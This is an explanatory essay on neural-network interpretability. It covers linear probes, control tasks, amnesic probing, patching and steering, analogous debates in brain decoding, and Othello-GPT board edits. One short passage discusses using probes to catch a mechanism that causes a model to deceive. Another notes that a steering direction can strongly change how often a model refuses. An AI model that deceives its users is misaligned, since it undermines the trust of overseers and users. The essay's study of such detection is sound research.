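# Reading the internal representations of neural networks before understanding what they do

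## What it means to read a representation and to know its function

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, image recognisers and most other current AI. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but nobody writes the rules it ends up following, which are encoded in millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers can record every intermediate quantity a network computes, and they can often recover familiar concepts from the recordings, such as whether a word is a noun or how many objects an image contains. Finding out what the network does with that information is a separate and usually harder problem. Researchers disagree about how useful it is to recover a concept without knowing how the network uses it.

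### Activations, layers and probes

A network processes its input in layers, each of which takes in lists of numbers and computes new ones. The list for one position in the input at one layer is called an activation. In a language model, the positions correspond to tokens (words or pieces of words), and one activation may hold several thousand numbers. A single number in the list may not mean anything by itself. Researchers more often look for directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list. The strength of a direction in a given activation tracks some property of the input. A property that a network represents, in this way or another, is called a feature. Not every feature is a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

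Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector at each position, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as two additions. Leaving out a rescaling step, they come to this:

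h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer and h″ is the stream as it leaves. Since every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the starting vectors for the input tokens plus everything that earlier components have added. Information from an early layer can therefore stay in the stream until a later component cancels it, and a readout at a late layer can detect information that no remaining component uses.

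The standard instrument for reading an activation is the linear probe. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear classifier probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a way to study what individual layers contribute. The researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, records the activation h for each, and fits a small classifier to the recordings:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

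W holds one row of weights for each possible label and b holds one constant for each, so Wh + b gives every label a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. With two labels, noun and verb, scores of 2 and 0 become about 0.88 and 0.12. Training adjusts W and b but leaves the network unchanged. If the probe then predicts the right labels for inputs it was not fitted on, the property is decodable from that layer. Even this modest conclusion needs care, because a flexible enough probe can score well on noise. Researchers guard against that with control tasks, in which the probe has to learn meaningless labels.

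### The task of the whole and the role of a part

In this literature, "function" can mean the task of a whole machine or the role of one of its parts, and the two senses are easily confused. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme of levels, a supermarket cash register. The register's function in the first sense is addition. It may add decimal digits from the right and carry, using either gears or silicon. Someone can be certain that it adds without knowing what a particular gear is for.

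A language model's task is known, but the dispute about reading its representations concerns their functional roles, meaning which later computations and outputs depend on a given representation, and how. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a description of a component's role can cover what makes the component active, what happens as a result, or preferably both. A probe addresses only the first, because it links an activation to properties of the input but doesn't show what the activation causes.

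### Decodable, used, explanatory

Knowing what a representation encodes can be very different from knowing how the network uses it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tiny network classifies restaurant reviews as favourable or not. Its last activation has three numbers: a measures the warmth of the wording, b the length of the review in words, and c the number of exclamation marks. The network computes 2a + 0b + 0.5c and outputs "favourable" if the result is above zero.

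A probe can decode length perfectly because b is the length. But the weight on b is zero, so changing b never changes a verdict, and the network does not use length. Exclamation marks are both decodable and used. A cool review (a = −1) with five of them scores 0.5 and passes, but setting c to zero lowers the score to −2 and the review fails. A researcher who had discovered only this still could not explain most of the network's verdicts, which depend on a, and would not know how the earlier layers compute a.

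If angry customers tend to write long reviews, a probe that learns to detect favourable reviews may put negative weight on b, because length helps to predict the label. This makes the probe more accurate, but its direction now points partly along a number that no output depends on.

Some authors would not call b a representation of length. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that Harding (2023) requires the system to use the information for its task, and also requires that the activation could in principle misrepresent the input. The 2025 paper keeps a similar use requirement but drops the one about error. Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition of a feature, while Lee and colleagues count anything that researchers try to measure or manipulate. Under the strict definitions, a probe can never find a representation by itself, so part of the disagreement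 is about how to use the word. The looser usage, which counts any pattern that carries information about something as a representation, at least does not settle the matter by definition.

Showing that a representation explains a behaviour takes more evidence than showing that the network uses it. A common form of explanation is a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers test whether the behaviour breaks without the circuit and whether the circuit alone can reproduce it. Barez and colleagues report that small circuits rarely pass both tests, and that circuits typically account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour. More generally, Méloux and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that, for common questions, even a record of everything the network computed fits more than one explanation.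 The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a dead fish appeared to show brain activity because the analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

### Changing an activation to see what depends on it

A researcher cannot separate b from c with recordings alone. The researcher has to intervene by altering an activation partway through a run, letting the remaining layers compute on the altered values, and comparing the output with the original.

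Ablation removes something. The crudest version sets a whole component to zero or to its average value. A finer version removes one direction w, for instance a direction that a probe has found, and leaves the rest of the activation in place:

h̃ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

If removing a representation makes performance collapse, something downstream depended on it. If performance doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere or reach the same output by another route.

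Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran this test on a task where the right answer is fully known. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which every closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes recovered the nesting depth from the residual stream, and predicted depth had a correlation of about 0.67 with true depth on the harder versions of the task. Removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy on those versions. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for a random link.

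It is safe to conclude only that the model can still do the task after these directions are removed from the residual stream. At one point the authors come close to saying that the model encodes depth and ignores it. But they also intervened on the vectors from which the attention module computes where to attend, and found that the same directions take part in that computation.

Patching replaces an activation with its counterpart from another run. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the researcher records activations while a model processes "the capital of Italy is", then inserts some of them into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the inserted activations carried the information that changed the answer. Patching cannot detect information the two runs share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

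Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used patching to show that probes can mislead in both directions. Their network counts shapes in simple images and keeps a vector for each small region of the image. They took an image with shapes A and B and a copy without B, then moved the vector at A's location from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, even though shape A looks the same in both images. Yet probes on the vectors at shape locations recovered the count poorly in those layers. In the final layers, probes on the same kind of vector passed 90 percent accuracy, but patching had no effect. A researcher who chose layers by probe accuracy would have studied the wrong ones. The pattern held across 20 image pairs, though the experiment used only one network and artificial images. With more shapes, patching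 moved the answer towards the other image's count without reliably reaching it, which fits the probe results, where the middle layers held only a rough trace of the total.

Steering adds a direction to a network's activations to push its behaviour towards a concept. The altered activation is h + αv, where h is the original activation, v is the direction and α sets the strength. The direction may come from a probe's weights, or from subtracting the average activation on one kind of input from the average on another. For example, subtracting the average for requests that a model answers from the average for requests that it refuses gives a direction that can strongly change how often the model refuses. If steering changes the behaviour, that is evidence that the direction has a causal influence. It is weaker evidence about how the network normally works because, as Barez and colleagues caution,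 steering can act through several features at once or through pathways that have little to do with how the model normally produces the behaviour.

A direction that measures a concept well may steer a model badly. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined how four models represent the broader category to which a term belongs. The category was linearly decodable in all four, but in Qwen3 14B the directions gave only weak control over the words the model predicted. In two smaller Llama models, the directions worked fairly well for both decoding and control. Lee and colleagues therefore separate the claim that a probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues (2024) showed that a suitable choice of geometry can unify the two, but their theory covers only a model's last layer.

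### Three senses of "before"

The claim that reading precedes understanding may be historical, meaning that researchers obtained a readout of some concept first and worked out its role later, or never. Papers and their dates can settle whether this happened in each case. Someone could also know how a system works before trying a readout on it.

The question may instead be how far a successful reading goes towards establishing a role. The experiments above suggest that a reading alone does not go very far. Barez and colleagues recommend probes for showing that information is present and for suggesting hypotheses, but reject them as evidence that a model uses the information. They add that a failed probe does not show that the information is absent. History does not settle the question, because a readout can come years before anyone knows the role and still contribute nothing to its discovery.

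A reading might be useful even while the representation's role remains unknown. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of deception, where it may be hard to tell a feature that merely recognises deception, say in a story the model is processing, from a mechanism that causes the model to deceive. A crude detector that flags both would still help to catch the mechanism. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and triage, but not for judging whether a model is safe. That distinction seems right, because a false alarm in triage leads to a second look, but a model that a probe has wrongly cleared doesn't get one.

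### Two working orders

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches to interpreting neural networks. Reverse engineering "identifies the roles of network components". The researcher takes the network apart, forms a hypothesis about what each part does, and tests it. Concept-based interpretability, which includes probing, "identifies network components for given roles". The researcher starts with a concept, such as "noun" or "deception", and looks for where it is in the network.

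A researcher who starts from a concept finds only what they thought to look for and could define well enough to label. Networks do not always rely on the concepts people would choose. Image models rely more on an elephant's skin texture than on its shape, and some have recognised fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A probe for "fish" might work very well on such a model without revealing that the model relies on fingers.

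The first step in reverse engineering, dividing the network into parts, is difficult because single neurons, the obvious choice, often respond to several unrelated things. Much of the effort since 2023 has gone into finding better parts, notably with sparse autoencoders, which re-express each activation as a sum of learned directions. Researchers then commonly label a part by collecting the inputs that activate it most and asking what those inputs have in common. As in probing, this produces a reading before anyone has shown what the part does. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has often treated such labels as conclusions when they were hypotheses.

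### The same argument about brains

Neuroscientists had this dispute earlier. In a typical experiment, a volunteer in an MRI scanner looks at two kinds of picture, and the researcher trains a linear classifier to tell from the pattern of brain activity which kind the volunteer saw. This is essentially the same method as linear probing. Researchers often infer that if information can be decoded from neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the activity represents. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) calls this the "decoder's dictum" and argues that it is false.

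Its best defence is that a downstream neuron can do roughly what a linear classifier does, which is add up weighted inputs, so the brain could extract whatever the classifier can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier is "informationally greedy": it uses any combination of signals that separates the two conditions, which may not be the combination the brain relies on.

*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* uses evidence from the visual cortex, which is comparatively well understood, to show that decoding results can mislead. Area V5, also called MT+, specialises in motion, and most of its cells encode direction. In the primary visual cortex, V1, fewer than half the cells are sensitive to motion. Yet one study the paper cites reports decoding accuracy of 86 percent in V1 and 65 percent in V5. Failure to decode can also mislead. In macaques, single-cell recordings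 show that certain face-selective regions strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but decoding from scanner data missed this. The paper also shows by simulation that a binary representation of numbers can be decoded from their decimal features, because the two codes, though different, map systematically onto each other.

Tying decoding to behaviour gives better evidence for the dictum than decoding alone. In a 2007 experiment, a shape's category could be decoded from two visual regions, but only one had a stronger signal when volunteers answered correctly. Ritchie and colleagues argue that this is still not enough, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses. They want a psychological model that connects the structure of the activity to behaviour in detail. Some studies have found, for instance, that people respond faster when the activity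 pattern lies further from the classifier's boundary. Ritchie and colleagues consider even these results only a step towards such a model.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) view decoding more favorably in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*. This is unsurprising, since Ritchie and colleagues quote earlier papers by Kriegeskorte as examples of the dictum. They say decoding can show whether a region contains particular information, and that it uses fine-grained patterns that older methods averaged away. Because researchers test decoders on new data, mistaken statistical assumptions tend to lead to missed information rather than false detections.

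They nonetheless list serious limits. Most decoders infer the stimulus from brain activity, which is the reverse of what the brain does, so they cannot serve as models of what it computes. The classifier's weights can mislead, because a measurement that contains only noise can receive a large weight if it cancels the noise in a neighbouring measurement. The meaning of a success also depends on how hard the test is. A decoder that tells one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog should work even on signals from the retina, which does not represent either category, so the test needs new cats and new dogs. They write that "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation", and they think a positive result constrains theories only weakly.

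The two papers disagree about whether linearly decodable information is even available to the rest of the brain. Kriegeskorte and Douglas hold that a downstream neuron with enough of the right inputs could read it out. Ritchie and colleagues deny that decoding shows this. They have a point about scanner data, since each measurement blurs together a great many neurons and no neuron receives the blurred signal. In an artificial network, however, a probe on the residual stream uses the same numbers that the next layer receives, and that layer's modules begin by taking weighted sums of them, so a linearly decodable property is available to them. Probing doesn't show whether any module uses the property, but the experimenter can test this by overwriting the numbers and rerunning the network as often as they like, which isn't possible with a volunteer in a scanner.

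## Grammar probes and the test of removing what they find

Linear probes began with images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio attached a probe to each block of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94 percent after the first block to 31 percent after the sixteenth. They explained the drop by proposing that later layers hold less information in a more usable form. A layer computes its output from its input alone, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality, it can lose information about the photograph but cannot add any. They illustrated the explanation with a picture of a lion next to the picture's file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion much more easily in the picture.

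A probe's labels can be anything a researcher is able to annotate, and for language the obvious candidates came from grammar. Barez and colleagues place the heyday of this work between 2016 and 2019 and credit it with a rich catalogue of the information present in activations. Many of the entries were single labels, such as a word's part of speech. In 2019 Hewitt and Manning looked for the structure of whole sentences. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "the dog barked", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "barked", so "the" and "barked" are two links apart. As *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) explains the method, they searched for a single matrix B that would give, for any two words i and j in any sentence,

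‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² ≈ number of links between i and j

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations at the two words. The distances they obtained correlated strongly with the distances in the trees.

The boldest claim concerned BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words. Traditional language software identified parts of speech first, then sentence structure, names, who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found the same order in BERT's layers and wrote that "the regions responsible for each step appear in the expected sequence". Calling a region "responsible" for a step is a claim about what the region does, but their probes measured where each kind of label was easy to extract.

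### Random labels as a control

A high score doesn't show that the activation encoded the grammar. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word from its activation could memorise a tag for each word and score very well. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much of a score could come from memorising.

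They probed ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, using a standard corpus with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a tag at random for each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary. They made common tags more likely, so that the mix resembled the real one. If "dog" happens to draw the tag for adverbs, every "dog" in the corpus counts as an adverb, whatever the sentence. They then trained a second probe of the same design, on the same activations, to predict the random tags. No rule of English helps here. The probe can succeed only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

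selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For a linear probe, and for a multilayer probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, the sums are:

linear: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

multilayer: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The two probes are nearly tied on accuracy. But the multilayer probe can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3 percent is poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. The linear probe's score is better evidence, though that probe also memorised a good deal. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on, the multilayer probe scored 92.3 percent on real grammar and 93.0 percent on the random version, a selectivity of −0.7.

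Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised the multilayer probe's selectivity on parts of speech to 16.6, with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly turns off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not help on that task.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Probes read parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), and earlier papers had taken this to mean that the first layer represents them better. But selectivity was higher for the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer because it is closer to the input. Probes still reached 96.3 percent on a version of ELMo whose upper layers had never been trained. Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend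 on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as Alain and Bengio had.

The control's weakness is that it attributes all success on random labels to the probe. The activation also contributes, because it supplies the word's identity, and some activations make that identity easier to use than others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although other tests had suggested that it was the most selective method in the comparison.

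Researchers have nonetheless adapted the random-label control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a given activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success is more common early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore assigns random labels to positions instead of words. A second control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it.

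### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple, selective probes. If the question is how much information an activation carries about grammar, they argued, the natural quantity is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

T is the grammatical label and R is the activation. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's expected prediction error, measured in bits, is never lower than it. Subtracting that error from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information between T and R, and a more accurate probe gives a higher and tighter bound. On this view, a weak probe underestimates the information in the activation.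 It also makes no sense, on this view, to ask whether the activation encodes the grammar or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can only learn the task from information that the activation contains. Memorising should not count against a probe on this view either, because knowing a language involves memorising many words.

The same argument has an awkward consequence. BERT almost certainly never produces identical activations for two different sentences, so in principle someone could work back from the activations to the sentence. The activations must then carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does:

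I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S))

where S is the sentence. Anyone who finds grammar "present" in BERT's activations in this sense has found only that it is present in English text. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the representation.

They also estimated how much information BERT adds to fastText, a set of word vectors that don't vary with context. English part-of-speech tags start with 3.61 bits of uncertainty. The fastText vectors reduce this to 0.39 bits and BERT reduces it to 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4 percent of the original uncertainty. For these tags, BERT showed a gain in only five of the eleven languages tested. For dependency labels, which rely more on context, the gain was positive in every language but never exceeded about 12 percent. Some of the part-of-speech gains were negative, which is theoretically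 impossible, so limited training data evidently made the estimates inaccurate.

The mathematics seems sound, but I think the argument weakens the notion of information being present more than it weakens the case for simple probes. A network's next layer can do only a limited computation on the numbers it receives, so the form of the information matters, as it did with the lion. Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommend studying "ease of extraction", but they don't define it. Two papers from 2020 propose ways to measure something like it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* measures how many bits it takes to describe both the probe and the labels it has to predict. *Pareto Probing* reports the probe's accuracy and complexity together, because a researcher can game either one alone.

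### Encoding what the task does not need

A property that is easy to extract from a network may still be there for no reason connected with the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by making a property useless. Their networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help to distinguish the three answers. They trained a comparison set of networks on the same number of ordinary pairs.

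Probes recovered tense about equally well from both networks. In one design, accuracy was 82.79 percent for the network that had seen only the past tense and 82.93 percent for the other, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Results were similar for the grammatical number of subjects and objects. Memorised words cannot explain the scores, because the probe's test sentences used different target words from its training sentences.

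Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which another training task had produced. When the researchers replaced these with random vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63 percent, still with hardly any difference between the two sets. So the networks had mostly kept information they were given. But the initial vectors cannot explain everything. In an artificial version of the task, the network compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of it, which suggests that spare capacity lets irrelevant information survive.

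These experiments show that a well-controlled probe can accurately detect a property even when the task gives the network no reason to use it. The networks were small and of older designs, and the experiments did not measure how often a large transformer carries useless information.

### Removing the information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, took the next step and removed the property from BERT's activations to see whether its word predictions suffered. Removing one direction isn't enough, because a second probe will usually find the same property along other directions. Their procedure repeats the removal:

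1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that every direction the probe uses becomes zero.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and project again.
4. Stop when the latest probe does no better, to within a point, than always guessing the commonest label.

The altered activations then pass to BERT's word-prediction layer. Any large deletion will do some damage, so the researchers also tested deleting an equal number of random directions. If that harms prediction as much, the damage from deleting the property is not evidence that BERT uses it. They also supplied the correct labels again and retrained the final layer to see whether the missing property explained the damage.

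The first experiment removed information from BERT's last layer with the input words visible. The unaltered model predicted about 94 percent of words correctly. All figures below are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
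| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The clearest positive result is for the twelve broad parts of speech. Removing them lowered performance by 32 points, compared with under 5 for random removal, and giving the labels back fully restored it. The errors also fit a loss of part-of-speech information. When the researchers hid each word and made BERT infer it from context, removing part of speech cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 percent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34. In the sentences they inspected, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

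Removing information about phrase boundaries, by contrast, made word prediction very slightly better, even though a probe could find the start of a phrase 85 percent of the time, against 59 percent for guessing. Elazar and colleagues think that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and still carry them, unused, in the last one. This fits their experiments on other layers, with the words hidden, in which removal did the most harm in layers 5 to 7 of 12.

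The fall from 94 to 7 percent makes the dependency result look much stronger than it is. An activation in this version of BERT has 768 numbers, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30, and deleting random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. With the words hidden, accuracy was 4.67 percent after either deletion, which by the researchers' own rule is no evidence that BERT uses the dependency information.

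Their main finding was that probe accuracy did not track importance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation was about 0.09 in size, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general. The phrase boundaries are stronger evidence, because one clear counterexample is enough to refute the rule that if a probe can read something at some point in the model, the model uses it there.

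Another limitation is that the method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can sometimes rebuild what was removed. When the researchers removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers still recovered most of it, scoring only about 6 to 13 points lower.

### Two studies from 2026

Newer work has found the same gap between what can be read from a model and what the model uses in much larger models, though its size depends on the model and the subject. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, discussed in the previous section, tests whether editing activations changes a model's predictions. Given "Paris is part of", the researchers subtract the direction for France, add the one for Germany, and count a success if Germany becomes more probable than France. In Qwen3 14B, the directions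 identified the right parent category for 80 percent of organisms, but edits succeeded only 12 percent of the time. For people and their occupations, the figures were 85 and 25 percent. For places, they were 76 and 55 percent, which is closer to how the other models behaved. For research topics, edits rarely worked in any of the four models.

Two controls strengthen the positive results. When the researchers shuffled the parent labels at test time, accuracy fell from at least 74 percent to below 2 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits along the extracted directions succeeded 56 percent of the time, while random edits of the same size almost never worked.

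The results depended heavily on how the researchers found the directions. An ordinary linear classifier reached 55 percent accuracy and 35 percent control in the same model. Deriving the directions from a linear approximation of the model's own computation, from the activation at "Paris" to a later activation at "France", raised those figures to 75 and 56 percent. This makes the Qwen result harder to interpret, because the model may not use the information it carries, or it may use it along directions that this method misses.

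In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) use an encoding probe, which reverses ordinary probing by trying to reconstruct the activation from properties the researcher already knows. This addresses the problem that ordinary probes' accuracies are hard to compare when their tasks differ in difficulty. In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, but this difference doesn't show that the speaker takes up more of the activation.

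The encoding probe fits a regression from a list of features (acoustic measurements, speech sounds, speaker, syntax and word vectors) to the activation, and records the share of variation left unexplained. The researchers then drop one group of features, refit the regression, and measure how much that share rises. If it rose from 40 to 42 percent without the speaker feature, that feature would explain two percentage points of the variation that the other features could not.

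By this measure, speech sounds and acoustics contributed more than the speaker in the basic model, although the probe accuracies might suggest the reverse. In a version retrained to recognise speakers, speaker information made up almost all of the activation in the top layers. Ordinary probes could still read speech sounds from those layers, even though the sounds explained almost none of the activation.

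The method tests the suspicion that prompted control tasks, which is that syntax is decodable only because words have typical parts of speech. If that were true, dropping the syntactic features from a regression that includes the word vectors should make no difference. It did make a difference in both BERT and the speech models, though the word vectors contributed more. The size of each contribution depends partly on how detailed a description the researcher supplies, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that syntax adds something.

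The encoding probe still involves no intervention, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot show whether the model uses a property.

### What probing first gained, and where it misled

Training probes was fast once the activations had been stored. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through ResNet-50, but they could feed a probe the stored activations for about 6,000 per second. Probes could also reveal a fault without any theory of what the layers do. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half. It trained successfully, and its overall error would not have revealed a problem, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half.

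Later tests also relied on hypotheses that came from probing. Elazar and colleagues had to find directions that predict part of speech before they could remove that information, and they describe their method as an extension of probing. Ravichander and colleagues see another use for probes when engineers plan to reuse a network's activations in a different system, because the information in those activations matters even if the original network did not use it.

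The mistake was to assume that a model uses information in the layers where it is easiest to read. In BERT with visible words, probes could read part of speech from every layer with over 80 percent accuracy, and the pipeline account assigned it to the early layers. But removing it did the most damage in layer 11 of 12, where performance fell by 41 points. With the words hidden, removal did the most damage in layer 12 and around layer 3, although probes read part of speech accurately only in the later layers. The comparison with the pipeline account is imperfect because Tenney and colleagues studied a larger version of BERT, but in both settings the probes pointed to the wrong layers, as they did in Huang and Chang's shape-counting network.

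Probe scores are also a poor guide to which models handle grammar well. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models and compared the scores with performance on BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs that differ in a point of grammar. The probe scores did not clearly predict the results, either overall or for particular constructions.

There is also some evidence that readability lags behind use while a model is learning. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 linguistic properties through the training of two models from Pythia, a family of open language models. At each stage they measured how readable a property was, using selectivity, and how sensitive the model's prediction error was to changes along the probe's directions, minus the same figure for a control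 probe. Sensitivity first peaked before the steepest rise in readability for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. Sensitivity then often fell, or rose and fell again, while probe scores usually kept climbing. The researchers did not remove anything, so this does not prove that the models were using the properties. But a probe's score late in training is evidently a poor guide to when the property mattered most to the model's predictions.

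## Othello-GPT: a board read from activations, then tested by changing it

Researchers had been reading grammar from language models for years before anyone tested the effect of removing it. With Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, researchers read the board from the model's activations and tested the effect of changing it in the same paper. The rules of the game also let them work out exactly how the model's output should change.

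In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The record of a game lists only the squares played, so a reader has to replay the moves to find out which colour is on a square.

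In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on such records. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square open to play, and nothing in the training data stated that the squares form a grid or that discs change colour. The main training set held 20 million games of random legal moves, so the model had to learn which moves were legal rather than which were good. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another model without any game that opened on square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This second model's error rate was 0.02 percent.

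### Reading the squares

For each square, Li and colleagues trained a probe to say whether it was black, white or empty, using the activation at the latest move. They tried a linear probe and a nonlinear one with a single hidden layer, on every layer of three networks. These are the lowest error rates they found for each network, in percent:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
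| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The untrained network serves as a control, as random labels did for the grammar probes. Even random weights pass on some information about which squares have discs, so a probe can beat guessing on an untrained network. But the nonlinear probe did almost no better than the linear one on that network, so its extra flexibility cannot by itself explain the 1.7 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

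### Changing one square

They then edited the activation until the probe reported a different board. The edit keeps the probe fixed and adjusts the activation x in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's reading, B′ is the original board with one square changed, L measures how far the reading is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. The researchers edited the activation after the fourth layer and after each later one, because attention keeps bringing in unedited information from earlier moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers write the board while others are already using it. Editing a single layer also helped, but less.

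To score an edit, the researchers counted the N legal moves on the altered board and took the model's top N predictions. They counted one error for each illegal move among the predictions and one for each legal move missing from them. If the altered board has ten legal moves and the top ten predictions include nine of them, the score is two errors. Over 1,000 boards that could occur in play, the average was 0.12 errors with the activations edited. With the activations left alone, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered boards.

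The same test on 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce gave an average of 0.06 errors, against 2.59 without the edit. The model cannot have memorised which moves follow from a board that never occurs, so later layers must be computing legal moves from the altered squares. This is better evidence that a model uses the information in its activations than amnesic probing gave for BERT, because the output changed to the moves that the altered board allows and did not merely get worse.

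Li and colleagues also used the edits to explain individual predictions. They changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the model trained on championship games, as expected if it had learned some strategy.

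### "Black and white" or "mine and yours"

The linear probes' failure depended on how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc from black or white to "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes on the same model then reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with at most 75.0 percent using the black and white labels.

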